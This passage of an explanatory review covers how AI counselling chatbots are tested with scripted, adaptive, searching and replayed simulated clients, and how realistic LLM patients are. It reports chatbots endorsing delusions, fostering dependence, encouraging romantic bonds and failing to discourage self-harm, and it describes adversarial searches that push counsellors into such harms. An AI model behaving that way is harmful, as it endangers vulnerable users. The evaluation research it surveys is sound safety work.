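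Free-form tests seem weakest on crises. Pombal and colleagues first included a criterion for safety and crisis management but dropped it because the models hardly varied. The patient and the counsellor either responded safely or refused to continue. In PsychePass, however, crisis ratings varied widely. The script may have revealed differences that free conversation missed, or the judge model may often have picked a winner between two adequate replies. Having experts mark each scripted crisis reply as acceptable or unacceptable would show which explanation is right.

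### What a script leaves out

Free conversation can reveal failures that nobody planned to test. The psychologists who read MindEval's conversations noticed that some counsellors kept patients in their comfort zone and avoided deeper emotional work. Others supplied every solution without first asking for the patient's ideas, which could foster dependence. One offered four options to a severely depressed patient with little energy, who might well have been unable to choose. Psychologists who read low-scoring sessions in *CARE-Bench* found counsellors that kept telling emotionally unstable clients to calm down, or pushed tasks on clients who already felt helpless.

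Most of these are habits that show over a whole conversation, so a judge model that checks for particular competencies at planned turns may miss them. A tester could also look for them in scripted sessions, but the script hides their effects on the client. For example, no counsellor can make Li Hua dependent, because her script has her find her own way of coping.

A script also removes the need to draw the client out. In a free session, a counsellor may learn of Lena's darkest thought only by asking the right question or earning her trust. The scripted Lena reveals it to any counsellor, including one that would never have asked. Such a counsellor could do well on crisis in the test but miss most of the crises among its real clients. Evoke-Sim's reveal policy avoids this problem because the client withholds a motivation or barrier until the counsellor asks.

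A scripted test also doesn't show how often a problem arises. If a counsellor mishandles 20 of 100 scripted crises, and does equally badly with real ones, it fails in about one session in 100 when crises occur in 5 per cent of sessions, but only one in 1,000 when they occur in 0.5 per cent. Free-form simulation can't supply the real frequency either, since the number of crises depends on the profiles and the client model. It can show whether the same clients disclose suicidal thoughts more often to one counsellor than to another. A developer needs records of real conversations to measure how often crises occur among actual users.

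Developers could combine the two methods by running free sessions first, having experts note what goes wrong, and writing a probe for each failure. To test the counsellor that offered too many options, for example, an exhausted client might say she can't face another list of things to try. A good reply would suggest one small step or none. Developers could then use scripted sessions to measure how often each failure occurs, and further free sessions to find new ones.

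A direct comparison of the methods would need counsellors with known faults. A researcher could tell one copy of a model to ignore hints of self-harm, tell another to supply every solution itself, and leave a third unchanged. All three would counsel the same clients with and without a script, and judges who did not know which copy was which would rank them. The script would probably reveal the first fault in far fewer sessions. Free conversation might reveal the second fault better, provided the client does not accept every suggestion.

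## Should the client keep to its script or react to the counsellor?

A tester learns little from a client who accepts every suggestion, but a client whom no suggestion can influence is also a problem. Li Hua arrives at her coping strategy at the scripted point whatever the counsellor says, so the counselling can neither help nor harm her.

An adaptive client chooses its next move in response to the counsellor's last reply, so the counsellor's replies shape the session. Suppose Lena, a teenager, says at turn 8 that her mother wouldn't understand. Counsellor A asks what she would want her mother to know, and Lena starts to talk about her grandmother's death. Counsellor B assures her that all mothers love their children, and Lena goes quiet. By turn 18, Lena has told A that her family would manage better without her, while B is getting one-word answers. A judge model can't fairly compare the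 counsellors' replies at that turn, because A has to assess the risk of suicide while B has to win back Lena's trust.

The tester can still compare how the sessions turned out, for example whether Lena ever disclosed the thought, or how many turns passed before the counsellor made a serious mistake. But these outcomes depend on how the client reacts, which Evoke-Sim controls with explicit gates and other developers leave to the client model. Either way, the test contains an assumption about what helps people that a fixed script doesn't need, and counsellors score well by fitting it. If the client model opens up whenever it receives sympathy, the most sympathetic counsellor scores best, even if real teenagers would find that much sympathy cloying.

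Chance also affects the results more with an adaptive client. A clumsy reply mostly lowers the counsellor's score on one competency at one turn if the client follows a fixed script, but it can change the rest of the session if the client adapts. Two runs with the same counsellor may then end quite differently, so the tester needs several runs with each client to get a stable result.

### The same patients in both designs

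Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, compared the two designs directly. They had GPT-5.2 write 50 patient profiles, each with a life situation, a psychological weak point, a plan for up to 20 turns and a definition of what would count as a violation. The violations were of six kinds:

- guaranteeing that everything will be fine
- taking on the role of a doctor or case manager
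- becoming the patient's main or only support
- confirming harmful beliefs
- condoning self-harm
- giving direct medical advice

In the fixed version, the patient starts with everyday troubles and gradually asks for more certainty or commitment than a chatbot can responsibly give. The patient follows this path whatever the chatbot replies. The plan sets themes for stages of several turns, so it is looser than PsychePass's turn-by-turn script. In the adaptive version, a planner checks each reply for signs that the chatbot is giving way and tells the patient model how to press next.

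Three chatbots from 2025 met all 50 patients in both versions. The average turns in the table count only the sessions with a violation.

| Chatbot | Sessions with a violation, fixed | Sessions with a violation, adaptive | Average turn, fixed | Average turn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
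| All three | 87.3% | 88% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Given 20 turns, the fixed path found a violation about as often as the adaptive client, with overall rates differing by a single session (131 out of 150 against 132), but it took twice as long. The difference in timing is too large to be explained by chance for any of the three chatbots. The smallest difference was 3.52 turns, for Gemini 2.5 Flash (95 per cent interval 1.72 to 5.33). A test limited to eight turns would probably have found far more violations with the adaptive client than with the fixed path.

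The choice of design also affects which chatbot looks most robust, so a developer who ran only one version could pick a different chatbot from a developer who ran the other. On the fixed path, Grok-3 had the fewest violations. With the adaptive client, all three chatbots had the same violation rate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went longest before a violation. Cheng and colleagues say they did not aim to rank the chatbots, and with 50 sessions each, some of these differences may be due to chance.

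It is less clear that adapting to the replies caused the violations to come sooner. In the published example profile, the patient spends the first six turns on café work and trouble with a roommate, so the chatbot has little chance to fail until later. The adaptive patient has the same background but also the explicit aim of reaching a violation quickly. If the patient on the fixed path had started pressing the chatbot at turn 2, the difference in timing might have been much smaller.

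To separate the two explanations, the researchers could record the moves that the planner chose for one chatbot and replay them unchanged to another. If the second chatbot failed just as early, the cause would be the harder pressure. If it lasted longer, adapting the moves to the first chatbot's replies must have made them more effective.

The two versions also found different mixtures of violations. Guarantees of safety were the most common kind in both, at 56.5 per cent on the fixed path and 48.5 per cent with the adaptive client. Within a given patient type, the fixed path usually led to a wider variety of failures, while the adaptive client tended to draw out one dominant kind. With patients who had a substance use disorder, for instance, every violation the adaptive client drew out was a form of dependence. This pattern would be expected from a planner that keeps pressing on the first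 weakness it finds. A fixed plan is therefore better for surveying twelve competencies, and an adaptive client is better for testing how quickly the counsellor can be pushed past a particular boundary.

GPT-5.2 wrote the definitions of a violation and then played the patient, the planner and the judge. The researchers checked the records for 20 randomly chosen patients by hand, but report no independent ratings by clinicians. If GPT-5.2 is too strict, both rates are too high. Its strictness may also differ between the versions, because the planner and the judge are a single agent, which in the adaptive version decides whether its own plan has worked.

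Every session ended at the first violation, regardless of severity, so a careless "you'll definitely be fine" would end it just as a remark condoning self-harm would. The results therefore cannot show whether a chatbot would have corrected itself in the next reply or said something worse.

The adaptive client also restores only half of the missing cause and effect. A weak reply leads to more pressure, but a good one doesn't make the patient feel any better, and the planner just searches for another approach.

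### Searching for the worst conversation

An adaptive client can also learn from one conversation to the next. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) treats testing as a search for the most harmful conversation a counsellor can be drawn into. It covers seven kinds of harm, including blaming the client, encouraging dependence and treating normal feelings as an illness. The counsellor can play four roles in each, depending on who starts the harmful turn in the conversation and how directly the counsellor takes part, which gives 28 combinations.

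For each combination, the client model holds a conversation of up to ten turns, and a judge model rates the harm from 1 to 5. If the rating is below 2, another component uses the judge model's comments to revise the client's approach, and the client model tries again, for up to five rounds. An archive keeps the worst conversation found for each combination, so the search has to cover all 28 rather than keep returning to the easiest one.

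Across eight counsellor models and 58 client profiles, between 91.4 and 99.7 per cent of the searches succeeded. A search counts as successful if any one of its attempts works, so these figures are not the share of clients a counsellor would harm. A counsellor that failed in 40 per cent of separate conversations would fail at least once in five independent attempts 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The threshold for failure, 2 on a scale of 5, is also low.

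Repeated attempts magnify the judge model's mistakes too. Suppose it wrongly marks one harmless conversation in ten as harmful. A safe counsellor would then appear to fail in 41 per cent of searches with five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). Keeping the worst-rated conversation makes a false failure more likely, since some conversations are rated badly only because of the judge model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues report that the judge model's ratings agreed strongly with people's, but they used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as client, reviser and judge.

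Nearly every counsellor's rate is close to 100 per cent, so the rates are of little use for ranking. The conversations are more useful, because an expert can read the worst ones, discard those where the judge model was wrong, and turn the rest into fixed tests for the next version of the counsellor. The developer can then measure known weaknesses under equal conditions and needs the search only to find new ones.

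### A patient who can get better or worse

Unlike either of these clients, the patients that Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* can benefit from counselling. Steenstra and colleagues say PsychePass makes scoring more stable, but object that it does not model how the patient's inner state changes or how harm builds up over several sessions.

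Their patients have alcohol use disorder and run on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each has ten psychological states, such as hopelessness, craving, motivation and the sense of being a burden to others, with a value from 1 to 5. After every message from the counsellor, the patient model works through five steps before it answers:

1. It interprets the message in the light of the patient's beliefs and wishes.
2. It updates the ten values.
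3. It writes down why they changed.
4. It chooses a way of coping with the resulting emotion, such as changing the subject or keeping a distance.
5. It writes the reply.

In the researchers' example, a counsellor suggests that a patient stop drinking altogether. The patient, who believes he is beyond help, takes this as an impossible demand. His hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, he concludes that the therapist has ignored his struggle, and he protects himself by becoming detached. The counsellor sees only his reply, which begins "Easier said than done".

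Between sessions, a language model writes a journal entry for the patient's week, updates the ten values again, and decides whether anything harmful happened, such as a relapse, an end to the treatment or a suicide attempt. It also records how much the patient blames the counsellor. The next session starts from the patient's new state. The researchers ran 369 sessions with 15 patients and six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and a character from Character.AI, a service for talking with invented personalities.

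This design can reveal a failure that a single scripted session cannot, in which a counsellor gives acceptable answers throughout but leaves the patient slightly more discouraged each week until he stops coming. The written reasons also let a developer trace the decline to particular messages.

However, a language model generates the patient's decline. No measurement shows that an unwelcome suggestion raises a real drinker's hopelessness by one point on a five-point scale, or that a score of 5 leads to a relapse that week. If a simulated patient relapses after a poor session, the result shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a relapse as a plausible outcome. Failures in the counsellor's own words are firmer evidence, because a clinician can check them in the transcript without trusting the ten values. For example, Steenstra and colleagues found agents that confirmed patients' delusions and failed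 to calm a suicidal crisis.

The number of crises differs between counsellors, as it does in free conversation. An agent that makes its patients more hopeless will probably face more suicidal statements and so have more chances to mishandle one.

### Replaying what real users wrote

A tester can also take the client's words from real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They selected 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, and removed identifying details.

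The test replays each stretch step by step. The tested model receives the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which a judge model scores. The software then discards that reply and continues from the original transcript, adding the reply the user actually received and the user's next message. The user's side is therefore even more rigid than in PsychePass, where the client model can at least answer a question before moving on to the planned theme.

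The main advantage is that real people wrote the messages. Moore and colleagues point out that the conversations are quite distinct and developed over a long time from each person's circumstances, which simulated users may struggle to match. The test is also almost identical for every model, because a model's replies can't change the client's later messages.

When the researchers tested both models on the same stretches of the original transcripts, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6 per cent of its replies, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o. This is a large improvement, and a fairer measure of progress than a comparison with the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o. Those had a rate of 86.2 per cent, but the researchers had deliberately selected stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly. A version of Grok 4.20 without step-by-step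 reasoning still had a rate of about 70 per cent.

Newer and larger models were not better in every respect. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal or romantic bond in 27.0 per cent of its replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge model, GPT-5.1, makes mistakes. In earlier work, the scoring method agreed with human labels in 77.9 per cent of cases, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

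Longer histories made some behaviours worse. When 350 earlier messages preceded a stretch of conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. A PsychePass session has about 88 messages. A counsellor that handles a crisis well at turn 18 may therefore do worse after weeks of conversation, and a short session will not reveal this, whether the client is scripted or adaptive.

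The drawback of replay is that the user's messages don't respond to the tested model. Suppose a user believes, with the original chatbot's encouragement, that he has found a hidden code in the Bible. A new model might have questioned this at the first message, but in the replay it enters at the tenth, with the original chatbot's enthusiastic replies presented in its prompt as its own. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a model might never reach such a point by itself. If it does object, the user's next message continues as if it had agreed, so the test can't show whether the objection would have reassured him, angered him or sent him to another chatbot.

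### Where current chatbots stand

Two other tests from 2026 use simulated users without a turn-by-turn script. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations used 157 simulated users, many designed as difficult borderline cases. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that the researchers had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

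Transluce uses profiles to steer its simulated users. Repeating the same profiles with each model makes the comparison fairer, though the conversations can still take different courses. To make the users more realistic, the researchers drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk with ChatGPT and Claude.

Recent models did much better than older ones when the user was obviously in crisis. They almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and more often helped the user reach another person. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The recent models were weaker when the danger was ambiguous. Many were still willing to help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the user was writing about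 themselves. However, other research, reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), found that chatbots recognise distress well but often fail to direct users to help.

Given these results, the latest models probably respond acceptably to most remarks as explicit as the one about hoarded pills in PsychePass, so that remark may no longer distinguish between them. Less explicit remarks, like Lena's, would make a scripted test more informative.

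The other test is an audit in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its system, SIM-VAIL, gives each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, obtaining reassurance or getting support for a risky decision. The audit ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

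Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was instructed to plan replies that suited the profile and were likely to bring out unsafe behaviour. It could end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, and otherwise stopped after ten turns. This resembles Cheng and colleagues' adaptive client, but Weilnhammer and colleagues also continued the shortened conversations to turn 10 to check whether stopping early affected the results. The results hardly changed.

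A judge model rated how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful). The average rating was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and highest for Grok 4. Newer models were generally safer than their predecessors, except for Grok. All nine chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, so the audit is less current than Transluce's. Behaviour was most concerning with users prone to psychosis or mania, and it grew worse as conversations went on.

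Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in effect been talking to itself, so the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its average rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's original 3.02. The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the GPT-5 user may press harder or more gently than the Claude user. To settle the ranking, the researchers would have to put all nine chatbots through both versions of the test.

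The three repetitions give a rare indication of how much chance an adaptive client adds. A rating from a single conversation had a reliability of 0.75, where 1 means that repeated conversations always receive the same rating, so about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between runs with the same user and chatbot. Averaging three runs raised the reliability to 0.90. However, the nine chatbots differed widely, which makes the ratings look more reliable. Among chatbots of similar quality, chance would account for a larger share of the variation, and a tester would need more than three runs.

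### Branching from a shared beginning

Weilnhammer and colleagues also combined a fixed beginning with a client who reacts. In each of about 500 conversations, they found the first reply rated 7 or higher and created two branches from that point with the same history. One branch kept the concerning reply, and in the other a language model rewrote it to be safer. The simulated user and the chatbot then continued the conversation in both branches.

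The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the branch with the safer version. Over the following five replies, the difference averaged about 0.4 points and did not fade noticeably. The branches were identical up to the rewritten message, so that message must have caused the difference, apart from chance variation, which averages out over the many conversations. The effect is small on a ten-point scale, perhaps because the user kept pressing towards the same aim. In a parallel experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message before the concerning reply, and the chatbot's answer became much safer.

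Testers could adapt this method to compare two counsellors. Lena would follow her script up to her remark about her family at turn 18. Both counsellors would answer it, and a judge model could compare their replies as PsychePass does now. The script would then stop, and Lena would react freely for the next five turns. A counsellor that asks about suicide would have time to finish its assessment, whereas in PsychePass the client may change the subject at turn 19. Testers would also see whether Lena says more or withdraws, and could repeat these five turns several times to average out random variation.

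The tester would still have to choose what the first 17 turns contain. If each counsellor holds its own conversation with Lena, one may have earned more of her trust before the remark comes. Giving both the same prepared history makes the comparison stricter, but they then have to continue from replies they did not write, as in DelusionEval. Running both versions would show how much the choice matters. If a counsellor does well with the prepared history but badly after its own 17 turns, it probably handles the crisis soundly, and the developer should look for the fault earlier in the session.

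## How closely does an LLM client resemble a real one?

Letting Lena react freely for five turns is informative only if she reacts roughly as a real seventeen-year-old would. This resemblance between simulated and real clients, called fidelity, also matters when a script runs to the end, because the client model still chooses the words and answers the counsellor's questions. Natural-sounding messages don't guarantee fidelity, because the session can still move too fast, and a hundred clients who each seem real can be far too alike.

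### Long messages and invented facts

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared simulated depressed patients with people, using 1,398 human conversations related to depression. For each conversation, they gave a language model a profile of the person and had it talk with another model acting as the counsellor. They tested seven models in two existing simulators. Patient-Ψ describes the patient's beliefs, emotions and habits in a structured form. Roleplay-doh adds principles written by experts and makes the model revise replies that break them.

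The people wrote 18 words per message on average. The simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319, depending on the model and the simulator, and their sentences averaged 15 to 28 words, compared with 9 for the people. About a third of the human messages contained a hesitation, an absolute word such as "never" or a word linked with low mood. More of the simulated messages contained one, but such words made up a smaller share of the text because the messages were longer.

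The researchers measured vocabulary by how many words a text runs, on average, before repetition lowers the share of different words to 72 per cent. Humans averaged 66 words, with a standard deviation of 24. Most of the simulators averaged more, up to 118, but none had a standard deviation above 10. The simulated patients therefore usually had a richer vocabulary than the humans and differed less from one another. Some of the human spread may be noise, since the measure is less stable for short texts.

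Simulated clients also make things up. Zhu and colleagues had a judge model mark every client message that introduced a fact missing from the client's profile. With the same AI counsellor, MIBot, the average share of such messages was 7 per cent for the real smokers, 55 per cent for the free-form client and 47 per cent for the gated client, Evoke-Sim. Releasing the profile piece by piece reduced invention only a little, but the test was stricter for the gated client because the judge model also counted facts from parts of the profile that had not yet been released.

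The human figure looks better than it should because each smoker's profile came from the same conversation that the judge model later checked, so the profile was bound to contain most of what the smoker said. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the comparison assumes real clients keep to one true account of themselves, which they do not always do.

An LLM client has to invent some details, because no profile covers everything, such as what the client had for breakfast. This becomes a problem when the invented details change the counsellor's task. If the LLM playing Lena invents a supportive aunt with one counsellor but not with another, the first counsellor will find it easier to make a safety plan.

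### Out of the problem by turn 3

Hoang and colleagues also had a language model sort the patients' messages by stage. In the problem stage, the patient is stuck in distress and describes it without much perspective. In the transition stage, the patient begins to reflect, and in the change stage they come to see or feel something differently. At every turn up to the 16th, more than 40 per cent of the human patients were still in the problem stage. The simulated patients had mostly left it by about turn 3, and by turn 4 their messages were becoming more positive. Hardly any of their messages were emotionally neutral, whereas 30 to 50 per cent of the human patients' messages were neutral at any given turn.

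This difference may be partly because the people had talked with other people, while the simulated patients talked with a language model that may have steered them towards solutions. The findings held when the researchers switched to a counsellor model trained on therapists' preferences, but that was also a language model.

Larger client models did not reliably resemble human patients more closely. In both simulators, gpt-oss-20b resembled the patients more than the larger gpt-oss-120b did, and the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked first overall. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models write too coherently and show too much self-awareness to sound like patients. The choice of simulator generally mattered more than the choice of model.

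*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) found a similar tendency to hurry among simulated clients. It compared 64 chats in which a counselling student played the client with 74 in which a language model did, using the same case studies. A classifier assigned 59 per cent of the human clients' statements to clarifying the problem and 11 per cent to solving it, compared with 45 and 18 per cent for the simulated clients. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, dates from 2023, so the gaps may be a different size with current models.

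To help check PSI-Bench, twenty mental health professionals read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one that better reflected how a real patient would communicate. In about 92 per cent of the pairs, the majority preferred the simulator that PSI-Bench ranked higher (kappa 0.82). This supports the broad order of the simulators, but the conditions made agreement likely. The two simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in a ranking of 14. The professionals also had a human conversation from the benchmark's own collection as a guide, so they and the ranking shared a standard. They read only the first three patient messages, so their choices cannot confirm what happened over 16 turns.

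In their comments, they described the less realistic patients as overly polished, unusually articulate about themselves, and too quick to come up with coping strategies. The more convincing patients wrote short, hesitant messages and corrected themselves. Li Hua, a 14-year-old who discusses her perfectionism in theoretical terms, has the same fault as the less realistic patients.

The human baseline in these comparisons is weak because many of the "patients" were not real patients. About two-thirds of the conversations in PSI-Bench are chats between crowd workers, and some of the rest are actors' demonstrations of motivational interviewing. Rudolph and colleagues used students. Actors in a training video may well reach a turning point faster than real clients do, because the video has to show the method working. If so, simulated patients are even further from the pace of real therapy than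 PSI-Bench suggests.

### Plausible patients who are all alike

Experts who read one transcript at a time often find simulated patients convincing. In *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing by language models, experts rated the simulated patients' conversations 4.65 out of 5 for realism on average. But experts can't tell from a single transcript whether the patients differ from one another as much as real ones do.

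Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found that 97.3 per cent of simulated patients with elevated symptoms satisfied a basic diagnostic rule for depression. But the simulated population was too ill. Scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with a maximum of 24, were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with real data. About 18 per cent of the simulated patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5 per cent of real adults.

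*The Average Patient* (2026) suggests an explanation for both results, which is that a model given only the patient's condition and severity answers every question at the level typical of that condition and severity. Such a patient reports nearly every symptom, so it passes almost any rule that requires particular ones.

They tested this idea on 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with eight questionnaires that real people had also completed. One was the PHQ-9, which covers nine symptoms of depression, each rated from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The researchers compared simulated and real respondents with the same total score, so differences in overall severity could not explain the results. This table illustrates the pattern with invented answers from four respondents, who all score 18.

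| Symptom | Real person A | Real person B | Simulated patient C | Simulated patient D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor sleep | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in appetite | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling worthless | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor concentration | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Slowed down or restless | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

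The researchers measured variation by adding up the symptom-by-symptom differences between two respondents, then averaging the sums over many pairs. By this measure, A and B differ by 12 points, and C and D by 2. Across the questionnaires, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times more than simulated ones with the same total. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, simulated respondents answered "not at all" at most 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for real ones.

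The models omitted some symptoms, mainly unusual ones. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, fainting appeared in 21 per cent of the models' responses, compared with 76 per cent for people with the same total scores. A counsellor tested on such clients would meet mostly textbook cases.

The models also overstated severity. A PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, but models told that they were mildly depressed had a median score of 12. Those told that they were moderately depressed had a median of 17, although the moderate range ends at 14. The models may have interpreted "mild" as the name of a diagnosed illness, which would justify a higher score. But when two models were told only that daily life was mildly affected, they still scored too high in at least 94 per cent of cases.

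*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias when six models played patients from five published case descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 6, the models scored 0.7 to 1.8 points above the patients' known scores, and further conversation increased the error. The models could play severe illness but not moderate illness, which Haase and colleagues call a "missing middle".

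These simulated patients barely varied when the models played them again. In Keough's results, however, a third of the patients moved to another severity category when a model answered the same prompt a second time. The prompts may explain the difference, because a detailed case leaves little for the model to fill in, while a model given no information about severity may produce a different level each time. This is a reason to fix the severity in the client profile when testing counsellors, so that one counsellor does not get a sicker version of the same client than another.

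### People who pretend are more convincing

Clinical psychologists sometimes study faked illness by asking healthy people to feign it. *The Average Patient* reused data from one such experiment, in which university students completed a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. Some had been injured; others had not, but the experimenters told them that an injury would reduce their tuition fees and that nobody would find out.

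The pretenders answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be due to chance. For the 17 models playing an injured student, the highest ratio was 0.37. A statistical classifier could tell the answers of 16 of the models from those of the injured students, but it could not detect the pretenders. The failure to detect the pretenders is weak evidence, because each comparison involved only 14 to 24 injured students.

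The people pretending to be patients may have drawn on bad weeks of their own, when they slept badly but ate normally, and so reported only some of the symptoms on the list. Language models do not yet imitate patients as well as untrained people do, at least on a questionnaire, but this comparison comes from one study of one kind of problem.

### How much can a hundred profiles differ?

The researchers also worked out an upper limit on how varied simulated patients can be, which they call an information budget. They measure variety in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The limit is

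H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σₖ H(Xₖ | Π)

H(X) measures how varied the complete sets of answers are. I(Π; X) measures how much information from the profile, Π, appears in the answers. The last term sums the randomness left in each answer, Xₖ, once the profile is fixed. Simulated patients can therefore differ only because their profiles lead to different answers or because the model answers the same profile differently by chance.

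A profile that specifies only one of four severity levels carries at most 2 bits of information. A pool of 100 equally likely profiles, like PsychePass's, carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. That is enough to make every client different, but running the pool with 12 counsellors yields 1,200 sessions with the same 100 clients. Giving each client a single script doesn't raise the 6.6-bit limit.

Chance adds little variety to the LLM clients' answers. For a given severity, the randomness in the models' individual answers allowed for only as much variety as 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets would give, depending on the model. For real respondents with the same total scores, the equivalent number was between about 1,300 and 12,500.

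Models also fail to use much of the information they receive. The researchers gave them 400 client descriptions from an existing simulator, enough for up to 400 different sets of answers. Only 43 to 68 per cent of the answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 per cent for real people. Adding a biography to a one-line description raised the variation only from 16 to 23 per cent of the human level. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either, and none of 52 configurations exceeded 57 per cent of the human level.

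Adding random noise can make an LLM client's answers as varied as real people's. But real symptoms tend to occur in groups, such as physical symptoms, and the noise obscures these groups.

Giving the model a real person's symptoms worked much better than giving it only a severity level. The researchers gave simulated patients actual PHQ-9 answer sheets as private background, interviewed them about all nine symptoms, and had another model rate the symptoms from the transcript. This restored half to two-thirds of the variation in the original answer sheets. It also made the interviews a better test, because patients with real answer sheets lacked about a fifth of the symptoms, and an interviewer that reported every symptom was right only 81 per cent of the time. With patients given only a severity level, that interviewer would have been indistinguishable from a careful one.

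PsychePass's developers could apply this remedy by listing in each profile the common symptoms that the client does not have. If Li Hua's profile stated that she sleeps and eats normally, a counsellor that assumed otherwise would make a detectable mistake. The remedy would not widen the client pool, whose members are all school students, and it is untested for personality or ways of talking.

### Clients who resist

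Several groups have tried to make simulated clients less compliant. *PatientAct* makes disclosure depend on trust. Part of the profile, such as the client's current concern, is always available to the client model. The rest is divided into memories, each with a trust threshold between 1 and 4. The client's trust starts at 2.5, and after each exchange the software raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5, or leaves it unchanged. If the counsellor approaches a painful memory too early, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back, without revealing why.

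Annotators with a background in psychology compared *PatientAct* with three other simulators without knowing which was which. They gave its clients 4.15 out of 5 for behaving like a real person in therapy, against 3.52 for Patient-Ψ, the next best. *PatientAct* scored 3.82 for authentic resistance, against 3.15 for the best competitor. Removing the trust thresholds lowered the rating for the pace of disclosure from 4.15 to 3.22, which is good evidence that the thresholds make a difference. All the simulators ran on GPT-4o, and the sessions lasted only 15 turns.

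On all five criteria, a judge model, GPT-5.4, preferred a simplified version that skipped the steps for choosing the client's reaction and behaviour, while the human annotators rated that version lower. A developer who relied on the judge model would have removed steps that made the clients seem more lifelike to people.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated client to resist the counsellor instead of instructing it to. They started with 1,849 counselling sessions and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite clients' replies at points where the counsellor had said something likely to provoke resistance. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the rewritten sessions, first by imitation and then by rewarding it for plausible reasoning about the client's motives. The trained client, ResistClient, cooperated in 61 per cent of its replies, compared with 88 per cent for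 Patient-Ψ. Counsellors rated its realism at 2.39 out of 3 and that of the next best simulator at 2.01.

Liu and colleagues give no cooperation rate for real clients in the same situation, so a lower rate does not by itself show an improvement. A language model wrote the examples of resistance used to train the simulated client. The same four counsellors did all the human work in the study, from checking the training data to rating the finished simulator, so they may have favoured the kind of resistance they had approved earlier.

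An earlier paper, *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025), focused on consistency. It divides a session into three states: not yet considering change, considering it, and preparing for it. The client moves to the second state only when the counsellor mentions the reason for change given in the client's profile, and to the third once the counsellor has addressed the beliefs that hold the client back. At each turn, software picks a type of response, such as denying or hesitating, based partly on how often human clients in that state responded that way. The table compares this client with simpler ones and with the original human sessions.

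| Client | Turns until motivated | Motivated by turn 20 | Receptivity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 9.8 | 96% | 4.12 |
| Profile and list of responses | 9.9 | 94% | 3.86 |
| State tracking | 18.6 | 69% | 3.32 |
| Human | 27.6 | 48% | 3.27 |

State tracking closed about half the gap in pace and nearly all of the gap in receptivity. The match in receptivity is partly built in, because the software drew its response frequencies from the same human sessions. The state-tracking client also followed its instructions better. When the researchers set receptivity to low, medium or high, experts rated this client at 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3, while the client with a profile and a list of responses seemed highly receptive at every setting.

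Experts still rated the state-tracking client's realism at only 3.16 out of 5, compared with 4.72 for the humans, who were actors in demonstration videos. The experts were co-authors and assessed six clients. The simulation ran on GPT-3.5, so a newer model might do better.

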